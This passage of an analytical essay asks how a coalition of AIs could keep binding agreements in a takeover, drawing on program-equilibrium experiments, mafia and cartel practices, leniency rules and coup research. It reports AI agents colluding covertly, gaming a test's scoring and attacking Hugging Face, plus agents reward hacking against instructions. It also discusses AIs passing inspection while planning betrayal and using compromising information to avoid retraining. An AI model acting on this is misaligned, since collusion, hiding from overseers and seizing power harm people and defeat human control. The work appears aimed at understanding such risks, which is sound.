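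Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. At that caution level, with information about how the programs behaved, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed. Every simulated population reached it as more successful programs replaced less successful ones. Programs that insisted on certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, so we can infer little from them about large AI systems, but the results show that partial inspection can sometimes be enough for cooperation.

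Duclaux and colleagues proved a result that matters more for a coalition and holds for any set of programs. If each player can always replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player, the stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. They give the example of testing a partner on a fixed set of cases, which does not rule out such a replacement. An AI that can tell the moment of victory apart from every test could pass inspection and still betray its partners at that moment.

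### Contests between visible programs

The theory's first trial was discouraging. In a 2013 tournament that Glass describes, people submitted programs that could read each other's source code. Each of the 21 entries played one round of the prisoner's dilemma against every other. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored their opponents' code and chose at random.

The original result was partly luck. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times, the original winner came third on average. The new leader cooperated with only three opponents, all of which always cooperated. It also stalled for nine seconds before answering, which was meant to make programs that simulated it exceed their ten-second limit. Programs that tried to analyse their opponents still did not dominate, but amateurs had written many of them in a hurry, so the tournament is weak evidence about what capable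 AIs could do.

Language models read such programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled nearly all the names in the code. An error rate of 12 to 16 per cent is high for a coalition staking everything on one partner, especially as the writers of these strategies were not trying to deceive anyone. More recent models would presumably do better.

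The researchers also had the model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated contests. In each of ten stages, two agents each wrote a new program after seeing the other's program from the previous stage, and the programs could read each other while they played. Some agents had instructions to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive where it helped. One deceptive agent planned to write a program that predicted its opponent's next move but looked like a simple rule of thumb. The deceptive agents attempted the most exploitation but did not score much more than their opponents.

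The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. Only about 10 per cent of later strategies were unrelated to the opponent's previous program, so the agents were still adapting to each other, but between stages. This limits what the experiment can show about a last move. Each stage lasted ten rounds in both the dilemma and the coin-collecting game, so the programs could respond to past behaviour and did not have to rely on reading code.

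A smaller test suggests that programs do not have to be identical to cooperate. The researchers asked pairs of agents based on DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar ones, but did not let the agents coordinate. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Because the researchers had told the agents to reward similarity, the test shows that they could write such programs but not that they would choose to.

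### Strategies written in prose

Glass replaced code with short documents in ordinary language. In each encounter, one player receives 60 units and either shares them equally or takes everything. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides what the first player's strategy requires. Nine strategies met in every combination, including with themselves, which gave 81 decisions. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with 79 and 78 of them. The scores of five strategies were:

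| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, unless they are too generous to others | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.7 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because every strategy except Generous took everything from it. Prose also avoids the problem of exact matching, since a reader can recognize the same policy in different words. But it leaves some outcomes unsettled. When two copies of Mirror meet, each does whatever the other would do, so their documents are consistent with both sharing and taking. The model chose sharing, apparently because it interpreted the strategy as friendly. Coalition members who relied on such documents would also be relying on how the interpreter tends to resolve these cases.

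Strategies that were willing to reward cooperation could also end up in conflict with each other. The Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because unconditional sharing helps cheats, while Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from Generous. The two therefore took everything from each other. AIs that disagree about whom to punish could have the same problem, even if they understood each other perfectly.

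Cooperation did well partly because Glass scored the units with diminishing returns, so 30 units were worth about 84 per cent as much as 60. If 30 units were worth less than half as much as 60, Selfish would take over. If they were worth exactly half as much, sharing would create no joint gain. Some AIs might value resources in direct proportion to their quantity, which would give them less reason to share the spoils of a seizure than AIs that wanted only a modest amount.

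In the game, players also cannot betray each other after inspection, because the language model decides according to the published document and the player cannot intervene. To get the same protection, a coalition would need something that kept carrying out its members' strategies after victory and that even its strongest member could not override.

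## Keeping agreements that the law forbids

Criminals and price-fixing cartels are the closest human parallel to AIs plotting against humans. They have to hide their agreements and cannot ask a court to enforce them, yet gangs move drugs across oceans and some cartels last for twenty years.

### How criminals hold their partners

People who steal from strangers may also steal from their partners. In *A matter of mistrust*, written for the RCMP, Canada's federal police, the criminologist Paolo Campana cites the memoirs of Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso who became a state witness. Buscetta recalled that mafiosi constantly suspected their associates and were quick to accuse them of breaking agreements.

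Making a recruit commit a crime helps a gang keep out undercover police officers. It also gives the gang evidence that it can use against the recruit later, as Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019) point out in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*. Gangs still sometimes admit undercover agents. The FBI agent Joseph Pistone, for example, spent six years inside the Bonanno family, a Mafia group, under the name Donnie Brasco.

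Gangs also recruit relatives, who may want the group to prosper and whose own families are easy to find. During the Sicilian Mafia war of 1982–84, killers murdered eight of Buscetta's relatives, including two sons and a brother, although none of them had any role in the Mafia. More died after he turned state witness. The early murders may have made him more willing to testify, because a dead hostage no longer binds anyone. Some gangs exchange hostages. An Italian state witness testified in 1992 that Colombian cocaine traffickers sent family members to Europe to guarantee their promises, and that their Calabrian partners sent hostages to Colombia.

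The threat of violence deters some members from cheating, but carrying it out attracts police attention and frightens the other members. Campana argues that too much violence can make a group unable to function. A gang therefore benefits from a penalty that somebody else will impose.

### Compromising information

Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can solve the problem by confessing to a crime, or by committing one in front of the kidnapper. Each can then ruin the other, so both have a reason to keep quiet.

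Compromising information works like a hostage, but it is easier to store, and the police carry out the punishment at their own expense. It can also bind people who will never deal with each other again. The threat works only if the police punish crimes that are reported to them but are unlikely to discover those crimes themselves, because a partner cannot threaten to reveal what the police already know.

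Gambetta and Przepiorka tested the idea on 186 students in Bologna, who played a game in changing pairs. Each player chose whether to trust the other or stay out. If either stayed out, both got €4.50. If both trusted, a coin toss gave one of them control of the money. That player could share it, so that both got €6.50, or take €8.50, in which case the other lost €1. Someone who expects every partner to take the money should stay out, because trusting would earn an average of only (8.50 − 1)/2 = €3.75.

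After eight rounds, the researchers labelled the 94 students who had chosen to take the money at least three times "hawks" and the other 92 "doves". In half of the design, the hawk label then became compromising, because a partner who had seen it could pay €0.50 after the round to make the hawk lose €4 if both players had trusted each other. Taking the money gains a hawk only €2 more than sharing it, so sharing is the better choice if betrayal raises the chance of the penalty by more than 50 percentage points. But a partner who cared only about money would not spend €0.50 on revenge, so the threat had the same weakness as King Stephen's.

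Without the penalty, hawks mostly took the money from each other. When the penalty was available and the computer showed everyone's labels automatically, hawks shared with each other significantly more often, though less often than doves did. In the last part of the experiment, players could choose whether to show their labels. Pairs of hawks who both showed them under threat of the penalty shared about as often as pairs of doves.

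That last result makes the method look more effective than it is, because these hawks had chosen to reveal their labels. Most hawks hid theirs, and did so more often when there was a penalty, even though their partners assumed that anyone hiding a label was a hawk. The automatic condition is better evidence that the threat itself changes behaviour. The choices in the other condition suggest that many people will not reveal compromising information even when it would help them, perhaps because nobody wants to go first.

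Real criminals appear to use it more readily. Campana and Federico Varese studied police wiretaps of two groups. One was a Camorra group from near Naples, with 51 members and about 1,400 recorded contacts. The other was a Russian Mafia group that had moved to Rome, with 22 members and 295 contacts. Members who shared information about violent acts contacted each other and cooperated more often. Blood relatives also cooperated more, but the effect was weaker, even in the family-based Camorra group.

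The pattern held for tasks in which violence was useless or harmful, such as laundering money. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that these members talked often only because they were planning violence together. But they may have committed violent acts together because they already trusted each other, and wiretaps of existing groups cannot show whether the trust or the violence came first.

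AIs could use the same device, with their developers in the role of the police. If two AIs each held proof that the other had misbehaved, and developers retrained any AI they caught, each would have a reason not to betray the other, provided it regarded retraining as a loss. The bond would be especially strong between copies of one model, since a developer who found a fault in one would probably retrain them all. But it would last only as long as the developers stayed in charge. A robber can still report his partner after the robbery because the police are still there, whereas AIs that had overthrown their developers would have nobody to report each other to when they began to divide the gains.

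### How cartels deal with cheating

Each member of a cartel is always tempted to cheat, because it could sell more by slightly undercutting the agreed price. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied how 81 international cartels dealt with this temptation. Authorities in the United States or the European Union had convicted all of them since 1990. The cartels had 7.4 members on average, with a range of two to 35.

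Eighty per cent of the cartels monitored their members by exchanging figures on sales, production or prices. Makers of insulated pipes had their auditors certify each firm's sales. European cardboard producers sent regular reports to Fides, a company in Zurich, which added up the figures and sent back the totals. Eighty per cent also assigned territories or customers to particular members, which makes cheating easier to see. Only one member of the vitamin B2 cartel produced in Japan, so its Swiss partner could check on it by reading Japan's export statistics.

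A firm may exceed its quota because it cheated or because its customers happened to order more. A third of the cartels could handle both cases without deciding who was to blame. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from those that had sold less. Suppose two firms agree to sell 50 tonnes each, but one sells 60 and the other 40. If the first then buys 10 tonnes from the second, both have produced 50, and the first has gained little by exceeding its quota.

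Only 19 per cent of the cartels are known to have retaliated against a member, although almost all of them could have. When the Danish pipe maker Løgstør refused the terms that ABB, the industry leader, proposed, prices in major markets fell by 20 per cent. The cartel survived, and its members went on meeting in smaller groups.

Levenstein and Suslow estimated how these practices affected the chance that a cartel would break up in a given year. They separated cartels ended by authorities from those ended by new competition or by their members' decisions, including a member's decision to confess voluntarily. Cartels with a compensation scheme were significantly less likely to break up for the second set of reasons, and cartels that retaliated were significantly more likely to.

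This can be reconciled with the theory of repeated games, in which the threat of punishment keeps the players honest. In the simplest version of that theory, nobody ever has to carry out the threat, so if a cartel has to punish its members, the threat has already failed. Levenstein and Suslow add that many of these cartels were really quarrelling about how to divide the market. Retaliation may therefore be more a symptom of a weak cartel than a cause of its collapse.

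The benefit of compensation is also less certain than it looks. The researchers counted a cartel as having a compensation scheme if it had used one at any time, and cartels that last longer have more time to adopt one. The same bias would make retaliation look safer than it is, so the bias cannot explain why cartels that retaliated broke up more often.

Cartels with many members were no more likely to break up than those with few. This is surprising, because if each member had an independent chance of defecting, adding members should make a coalition more fragile. Many of the large cartels relied on trade associations, which collected information and settled disputes. Actively using a trade association made a cartel less likely to break up on its own but more likely to be ended by the authorities, because it left a trail of evidence. A secret coalition of AIs would also have to choose between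 keeping good records and staying secret.

Cartels were also more likely to break up when a member did not earn enough to pay the interest on its debts, though general interest rates had no detectable effect. A firm in that position may not survive to enjoy future cartel profits, so the *F* in its decision is small. One desperate member can therefore endanger a coalition, even if the others are able to wait.

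### How long cartels last

The cartels in this sample lasted 8.1 years on average. Half lasted at least seven years, and just under a tenth lasted two years or less. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* (2025) covers all 120 cartels that the Brazilian competition authority punished between 1999 and 2022. These lasted only four years on average. About a fifth lasted less than three months, while the longest, including cartels in cement and salt, lasted about twenty years.

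The Brazilian sample includes local and national cartels as well as international ones, which may explain some of the difference. A cartel can also end early because it succeeded. Firms that agree to rig a single auction have no reason to continue the agreement after winning it.

Almost 80 per cent of the international cartels ended when the authorities intervened. About a sixth had already broken up because of cheating or outside competition, and Levenstein and Suslow identify cheating as the main cause in only six cases. In many of the others, cheating was common but members tolerated it. The vitamin B6 cartel collapsed because Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993. Even a binding agreement among the members could not have prevented this, because those producers were outside the cartel.

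But the figure of 80 per cent overstates the role of the authorities, because some interventions began when a member confessed after falling out with the others. Shell reported the European wax cartel in March 2005, a month after the members had met and failed to agree on prices. In another case, a maker of laminated tubes confessed because it wanted to sell in the United States, which its cartel had forbidden.

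### Leniency for the first to confess

Since 1993, the first cartel member to come forward in the United States has automatically avoided fines and prison, as long as no investigation has begun. Applications for this leniency rose from about one a year to about two a month. The European Union introduced a similar policy in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002.

Suppose two firms have fixed their prices, and each expects to earn another 40 from the cartel. Each would be fined 60 if convicted. If neither confesses, the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of convicting them. Silence is then worth 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 34 to each firm, if they keep their profits until a conviction. A confession ends the cartel at once. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would also pay the 60 fine itself, so neither would confess.

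Now suppose that the first firm to confess pays nothing. If both rush to the authorities, each has an even chance of arriving first, so each expects to lose 30. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Firm B stays silent | Firm B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stays silent | 34, 34 | −60, 0 |
| Firm A confesses | 0, −60 | −30, −30 |

This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that expects its partner to stay silent does best by staying silent too. But a firm that expects its partner to confess should try to get there first. Let *r* be the chance, in Firm A's opinion, that Firm B will confess. Silence is worth 34(1 − *r*) − 60*r* to Firm A, and confession is worth −30*r*. Confession is better if

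*r* > 34/64

which is about 53 per cent. Two firms that trust each other moderately well will therefore keep quiet.

If the authorities become suspicious and the chance of conviction rises to 50 per cent, mutual silence is worth only 40 − 30 = 10. Firm A should then confess if *r* is more than 10/40, or 25 per cent. Once the chance of conviction exceeds two thirds, each firm does better by confessing whatever it expects the other to do, so the firms are in a true prisoner's dilemma. Yet both would lose less by staying silent than by racing to confess. Two AIs that could verifiably commit to silence would avoid the race, but human firms have no reliable way to make such a commitment.

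Firms seem to weigh what a cartel is worth before they report it. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already facing charges over vitamins, gave evidence about a cartel in methionine, an additive for animal feed. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices, and the American company Monsanto had refused to join it. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention another cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market. It was later fined for the methylglucamine cartel.

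Leniency makes compromising information less effective at binding partners, because a partner can reveal the secret without being punished. But it can also help a cartel discipline its members. Gambetta and Przepiorka cite a 2015 experiment by Bigoni and colleagues in which participants reported their cartels to punish partners who had cheated. According to theoretical work by Giancarlo Spagnolo, which Levenstein and Suslow discuss, a partial reduction in fines can even make collusion easier. A betrayed firm pays a smaller fine when it reports the cartel in revenge, while the remaining fine still gives loyal members a reason not to confess. The safest policy for breaking up a cartel is therefore to waive the entire fine for the first firm to confess.

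### The cartels nobody caught

Almost everything known about modern illegal cartels comes from those that the authorities caught, and these are probably not typical. Suppose that half of 100 cartels would last two years and the other half ten, and that the authorities have a 5 per cent chance of catching each one in any year. They would catch about 10 per cent of the short-lived cartels and 40 per cent of the long-lived ones. Long-lived cartels would then make up four fifths of the known cases but only half of the total.

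Levenstein and Suslow accept that their average of 8.1 years may be too high, because some cartels probably collapse within weeks and leave no trace. But the authorities may also miss the most successful cartels. Rhône-Poulenc's choice suggests that firms confess to failing cartels and hide profitable ones, which would make known cartels look less stable than cartels in general. Nobody knows which of these opposing biases is larger.

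Changes in policy also affect the sample. When enforcement becomes stricter, the weakest cartels may break up before the authorities find them, so the cartels they do find will be older. Cartels that ended with an amnesty application had lasted 10.3 years on average, but this does not show that amnesty makes cartels last longer.

### AI agents that cooperated without permission

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI joined an attack on another company without being asked to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. Two staff members from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning.

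OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart. Some had tasks that turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to trick the test's scoring system. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

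METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring system or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared resources or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
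| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or returning a favour | 21 |

These classifications, which METR did not check in detail, suggest that most of the agents joined because they expected the attack to help with their own tasks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents also became more capable by using methods others had shared. An agent could therefore gain immediately from joining, without trusting anyone to reward it later.

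Imitation also seems to have played a part. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. One acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. Another refused because it considered the activity malicious.

Cooperation on this scale still had a familiar commitment problem, since each agent could have worked only on its own task and used whatever the others discovered. METR noticed no agents doing this, and found that explicit trades made up a very small part of the messages. Instead, agents often gave away discoveries that could no longer help them. They had similar tasks and nearly all ran on the same model, and one OpenAI researcher said their training had included some collaboration with other agents.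 To cooperate, such agents may need little more than a way to find each other.

Besides sharing information, some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Many of them believed they had already disqualified themselves, in which case they had little to lose. But one agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it went ahead, although METR could not confirm this. It had no formal contract and had pledged nothing that it would lose by refusing.

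The agents did build one tool that a coalition with binding agreements would need. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys for cryptographic signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature proves who sent a message but does not oblige the sender to keep a promise. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Hardly any of the agents considered informing on the others. In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six in which an agent thought about alerting humans, and none in which one tried. However, nobody had offered the agents leniency or a reward, and some saw no way to report what was happening, so they were not necessarily more loyal than cartel members. The incident shows that they cooperated readily when betrayal would have gained them little, but it provides almost no evidence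 of how they would have responded to a good offer. METR may also have overestimated their altruism, because it relied on AI models to read most of the transcripts and warns that these models often judged the agents' conduct too charitably.

Agents can also misbehave in the same way without imitating one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Sumer Vaid, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test. Agents could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33 per cent cheated in the first round when they worked in teams that shared a record of each member's work.

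A further experiment traced the apparent effect of being in a team to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases, or 44 per cent. They had not formed any agreement and had only inferred that cheating would get their code accepted. The agents in teams had no cheating teammates to copy in the first round, because the record was still empty.

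In later rounds the record showed whose code had passed, so agents might have copied a teammate's cheat after seeing it accepted. Cheating can therefore become common in a group without any promises, at least when each agent can cheat alone. It is less clear that shared incentives or imitation could keep a group cooperating if one member's success depended on another's sacrifice.

Copies of the same model also don't always have the same goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first, and they had four hours to react to each other. The three agents could agree to finish one version and abandon the other two. But two of them would then have to give up their assigned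 task, and either could gain by quietly going back to it, so they would have a use for a binding agreement, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

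## Resisting attempts to split the coalition

Nobody offered the agents that attacked Hugging Face a reward for informing on the others. Rulers who fear a coup routinely offer such rewards, and they have other ways to break up a coalition before it acts. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga 2013) cites Milan Svolik's count of 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups, in which soldiers or officials inside the state try to seize control of it, removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

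### The risk of recruiting

Plotters need help, but anyone they ask may report them. Suppose each person they approach has a 5 per cent chance of informing, independently of the others. The chance that the plot stays secret falls below half after they approach 14 people, and after 20 it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

More recruits also make the coup more likely to succeed if it stays secret. Suppose a coup that stays secret has a 50 per cent chance of success with ten recruits and an 80 per cent chance with 20. Multiplying by the chances of keeping the secret gives overall chances of 0.60 × 0.5 = 30 per cent and 0.36 × 0.8 = 29 per cent, so doubling the number of recruits would not help the plotters.

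The risk that a recruit informs probably rises as the plot grows. Plotters presumably start with the people they trust most, so later recruits are less reliable. A recruit who learns that many others already know also has more reason to expect a leak, and anyone who expects a leak does best to inform first, which is why cartel members race to confess. Qi (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, adds that siding with the ruler can be safer even without a leak, because the ruler's rewards are predictable, whereas the plotters may fail, break their promises or purge their helpers.

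### Joining the side that will win

An officer who wants the ruler gone may still refuse to join a coup that looks likely to fail. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, assume that each participant gains *b* if the coup succeeds and loses *k* if it fails. Someone who thinks it will succeed with probability *P* should join if *Pb* is greater than (1 − *P*)*k*, which means that

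*P* > *k*/(*b* + *k*)

An officer who would gain 30 from a successful coup and lose 70 from a failed one should join only if the chance of success is above 70 per cent. Suppose the coup succeeds if at least half of the officers join. They will all join and win if they expect each other to join, and all stay out if they expect each other to stay out, even if their opinion of the ruler is the same in both cases. If they stay out, the problem is a failure to coordinate rather than a commitment problem, because none of them wants to betray the others.

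Singh's *Seizing power* argues that real coups work in much this way, drawing on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. It finds a strong correlation between a coup's success and its leaders' ability to make victory look inevitable. Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They joined the side that seemed more likely to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'. If so, rebels who seize a radio station would gain more from announcing that the army is already with them than from explaining their cause.

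The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows that a stronger force can lose when people expect its soldiers to desert. By Singh's account, the plotters had much more military power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and soon lost.

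Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were considering joining them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down, and support for it collapsed. Ideology clearly mattered here, but the case also fits Singh's theory fairly well. Because officers regarded the emperor as divine, each of them could tell from his order which side the others would take.

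A broadcast alone is not enough for a coup to succeed. Turkish rebels seized a major television station in 2016, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. In December 2025, soldiers announced on Benin's state television that they had taken control, but the government had regained it a day later, according to QOSHE's *Coup contagion?* (2025). The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* also raises the possibility that rebel broadcasts are unconvincing when the ruler is popular. If so, the correlation Singh found would overstate the effect of the broadcast itself.

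### How rulers keep plotters apart

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999), the classic account of these methods, examines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Coup-proofing is what a regime does to prevent a military coup. The three regimes gave sensitive posts to people with special loyalties, built armed forces parallel to the regular army, and set several security agencies to watch the army and one another. They also encouraged technical expertise among regular officers and found the money for all this. Syria had three successful coups in 1949 alone, but Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in 1970, still ruled when Quinlivan wrote.

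Asad relied on his fellow Alawites, a religious minority of about 12 per cent of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. Keeping order during an internal conflict can take 20 security personnel per 1,000 people. Such a ruler cannot govern through the favoured group alone, but can reserve the posts from which a coup could start for members of that group.

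Selective rewards of this kind exploit a commitment problem. Plotters can promise favoured officers that they will keep their privileges under a new government, but the officers have little reason to believe it. If the ruler pays more than the plotters could ever offer, even a fully reliable promise would not win the officers over, because the obstacle is then a conflict of interest. Rewarding the whole army is riskier. Jonathan Powell points out in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) that more resources should make soldiers less willing to rebel but better able to. Sudduth's review of the research, *Coup-proofing and civil war* (2016), reports that higher military spending goes with more successful coups.

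Informers exploit private information, because a plotter cannot tell an informer from a genuine malcontent by asking. Rival agencies increase the plotters' risk of discovery. If three agencies each have an independent 30 per cent chance of discovering a plot, the chance that at least one does is 66 per cent. Since each agency reports to the ruler separately, bribing one does not silence the others.

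Rotating officers also exploits private information, because officers need time to learn whom they can trust. Risa Brooks writes that regular rotations and purges in Saddam Hussein's Iraq left few officers in place long enough to contemplate a coup, let alone organise one. Rotation adds a commitment problem too, because officers who expect to part within a year have little future cooperation to lose by betraying each other.

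Purges can provoke the coup the ruler fears, since officers who expect to lose their commands have a reason to strike first. Koga argues that rulers therefore purge when officers are temporarily least able to coordinate, such as just after a successful or failed coup. Data on 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003 support this. Such a purge exploits the officers' failure to coordinate, since together they might have been strong enough to resist.

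Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, distinguishes selective terror, which protects a regime, from indiscriminate terror, which topples it. This is probably because an officer gains nothing by staying loyal if the ruler may kill him anyway. Fear can also help the plotters, because officers who expect the winners to purge everyone who stood aside will hurry to take a side. But Capozza argues that this helps a coup only up to a point. Purges also harm those who carry them out, and officers have no good reason to join a junta that frightens them too much.

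### What a second army changes

Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived, so his cases cannot show how many rulers used the same methods and fell. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) covers both outcomes. It examines counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside the regular army's command. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin, 2021) describes the data she assembled for her later book, which cover security forces in 110 countries over fifty years.

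Coups against rulers who counterbalanced were less likely to succeed. But these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and an attempt was more likely in the year after they created a new force. De Bruin argues that this is because regular soldiers resent the new rival. Rulers may also create new forces when they already expect a coup, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* notes that her data cannot rule this out. The odds of an attempt rose after rulers created popular militias and intelligence services, but not significantly after they created presidential guards or militarised police.

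A second force might defeat a coup in two ways. Its commanders seldom meet those of the regular army, which makes it hard for the two groups to coordinate. The second force's commanders also have reason to fear that a new government would disband it, since it was built to protect the old one. De Bruin looked at 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed, and found the second mechanism much more prominent.

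Suppose a guard commander has a post worth 50 to him. Plotters offer him a ministry worth 80, and with his help the coup would have an 80 per cent chance of success. He gets nothing if it fails. If he could rely on the promise, joining would be worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 and he would accept. If he thinks the plotters are only 50 per cent likely to keep it, joining is worth 32 and he defends the ruler. He will join only if he is at least 78 per cent sure that they will keep their promise.

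Other evidence on counterbalancing is mixed. According to Sudduth, Jonathan Powell found that larger paramilitary forces were associated with fewer coup attempts and fewer successes, but that the number of separate forces had no effect. Böhmelt and Pilster found no relationship between counterbalancing and coup success. Baker and colleagues found more coup-proofing in regimes that their model rated as weaker, perhaps because threatened rulers are the ones who adopt it. Some forces may also work by obstructing plotters directly, which hinders any coalition, however much its members trust each other. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, which covers coups from 1950 to 2017, found that coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and that presidential guards made capture less likely.

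A second army can also turn a quick coup into a long fight. De Bruin found that coups were more likely to escalate into civil war where an armed counterweight existed. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and a second coup in 1965 that became a civil war.

### Why about half of all coups succeed

Despite these obstacles, coup plotters succeed about half the time. Qi counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, 245 of which (49.9 per cent) succeeded. Baker and colleagues use a different dataset, which counts the years in which each country had at least one coup attempt. It records 839 such country-years between 1950 and 2021, and plotters succeeded in 376 of them (45 per cent).

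The success rate depends somewhat on what counts as an attempt. The second dataset labels 198 of its cases as conspiracies, and none succeeded. Some may have that label because they failed, since a plot that the police uncover early never becomes anything more than a conspiracy. Without those cases, the success rate is 59 per cent. At the other extreme, 71 of the 82 coups with broad popular support succeeded.

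These figures cover only groups that attempted a coup, and most groups of discontented officers never try. They therefore don't show an average group's chance of taking power. Suppose that 90 of 100 possible plots have a 10 per cent chance of success and the other ten have a 50 per cent chance. If only those ten go ahead, half of all attempts will succeed, although the average chance across all 100 plots was 14 per cent. Coup attempts are rare, and Qi's 491 are spread over more than 12,000 country-years, or about one every 25 years per country.

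Capozza takes this reasoning further, arguing that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. By the rule for joining a coup, they act when the chance of success reaches *k*/(*b* + *k*), which is one half if winning would be as good as losing would be bad. The success rate of coups therefore reflects how plotters weigh risk and reward rather than how weak the regimes are. If a ruler in that even case doubled the penalty for failure, plotters would wait for a two in three chance, so there would be fewer coups but a larger share would succeed.

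This would explain why the success rate has stayed roughly level while attempts have become less common. It would also mean that if binding agreements suddenly let plotters trust each other, more plots would reach the threshold, so attempts would increase but the success rate would hardly rise.

The theory fits the world as a whole better than it fits particular countries. In Qi's data, Venezuelan plotters failed in all 13 of their attempts. If each attempt had stood an even chance, the probability of 13 failures would be about one in 8,000. De Bruin found that plotters facing a second army attempted just as many coups but succeeded less often, whereas perfectly calculating plotters would have attempted fewer and succeeded at the same rate as before. Some plotters evidently misjudge their chances, or are desperate enough to act on poor ones.

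### Splitting a coalition that can bind itself

People trying to divide a coalition of AIs would be in the ruler's position. The table shows how well each tactic would work if the members could verify one another's commitments.

| Tactic | What it mainly exploits | Against members who can bind themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Rival forces | Commitment problem | Weaker, because plotters can guarantee the rival force's future |
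| Informers | Private information | Still works on candidates who have not yet committed |
| Rotation | Private information | Weaker if inspection can replace long acquaintance |
| Selective rewards | Commitment problem or conflict of interest | Still works if the better offer comes first |
| Purges | Failure to coordinate | Still removes members, however loyal they are |
| Rumours of desertion | Failure to coordinate | Weaker among members, who can check |

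Verifiable commitments can help with coordination if they are conditional. An officer who would be ruined by joining a small coup could safely commit to joining if at least half of the others commit too, because nobody has to act if too few do. But a coup also depends on people outside the agreement. Yeltsin's reports of desertion influenced the public and the wider army as well as the plotters. A coalition of AIs, too, would have to worry about what other AIs and humans expected to happen.

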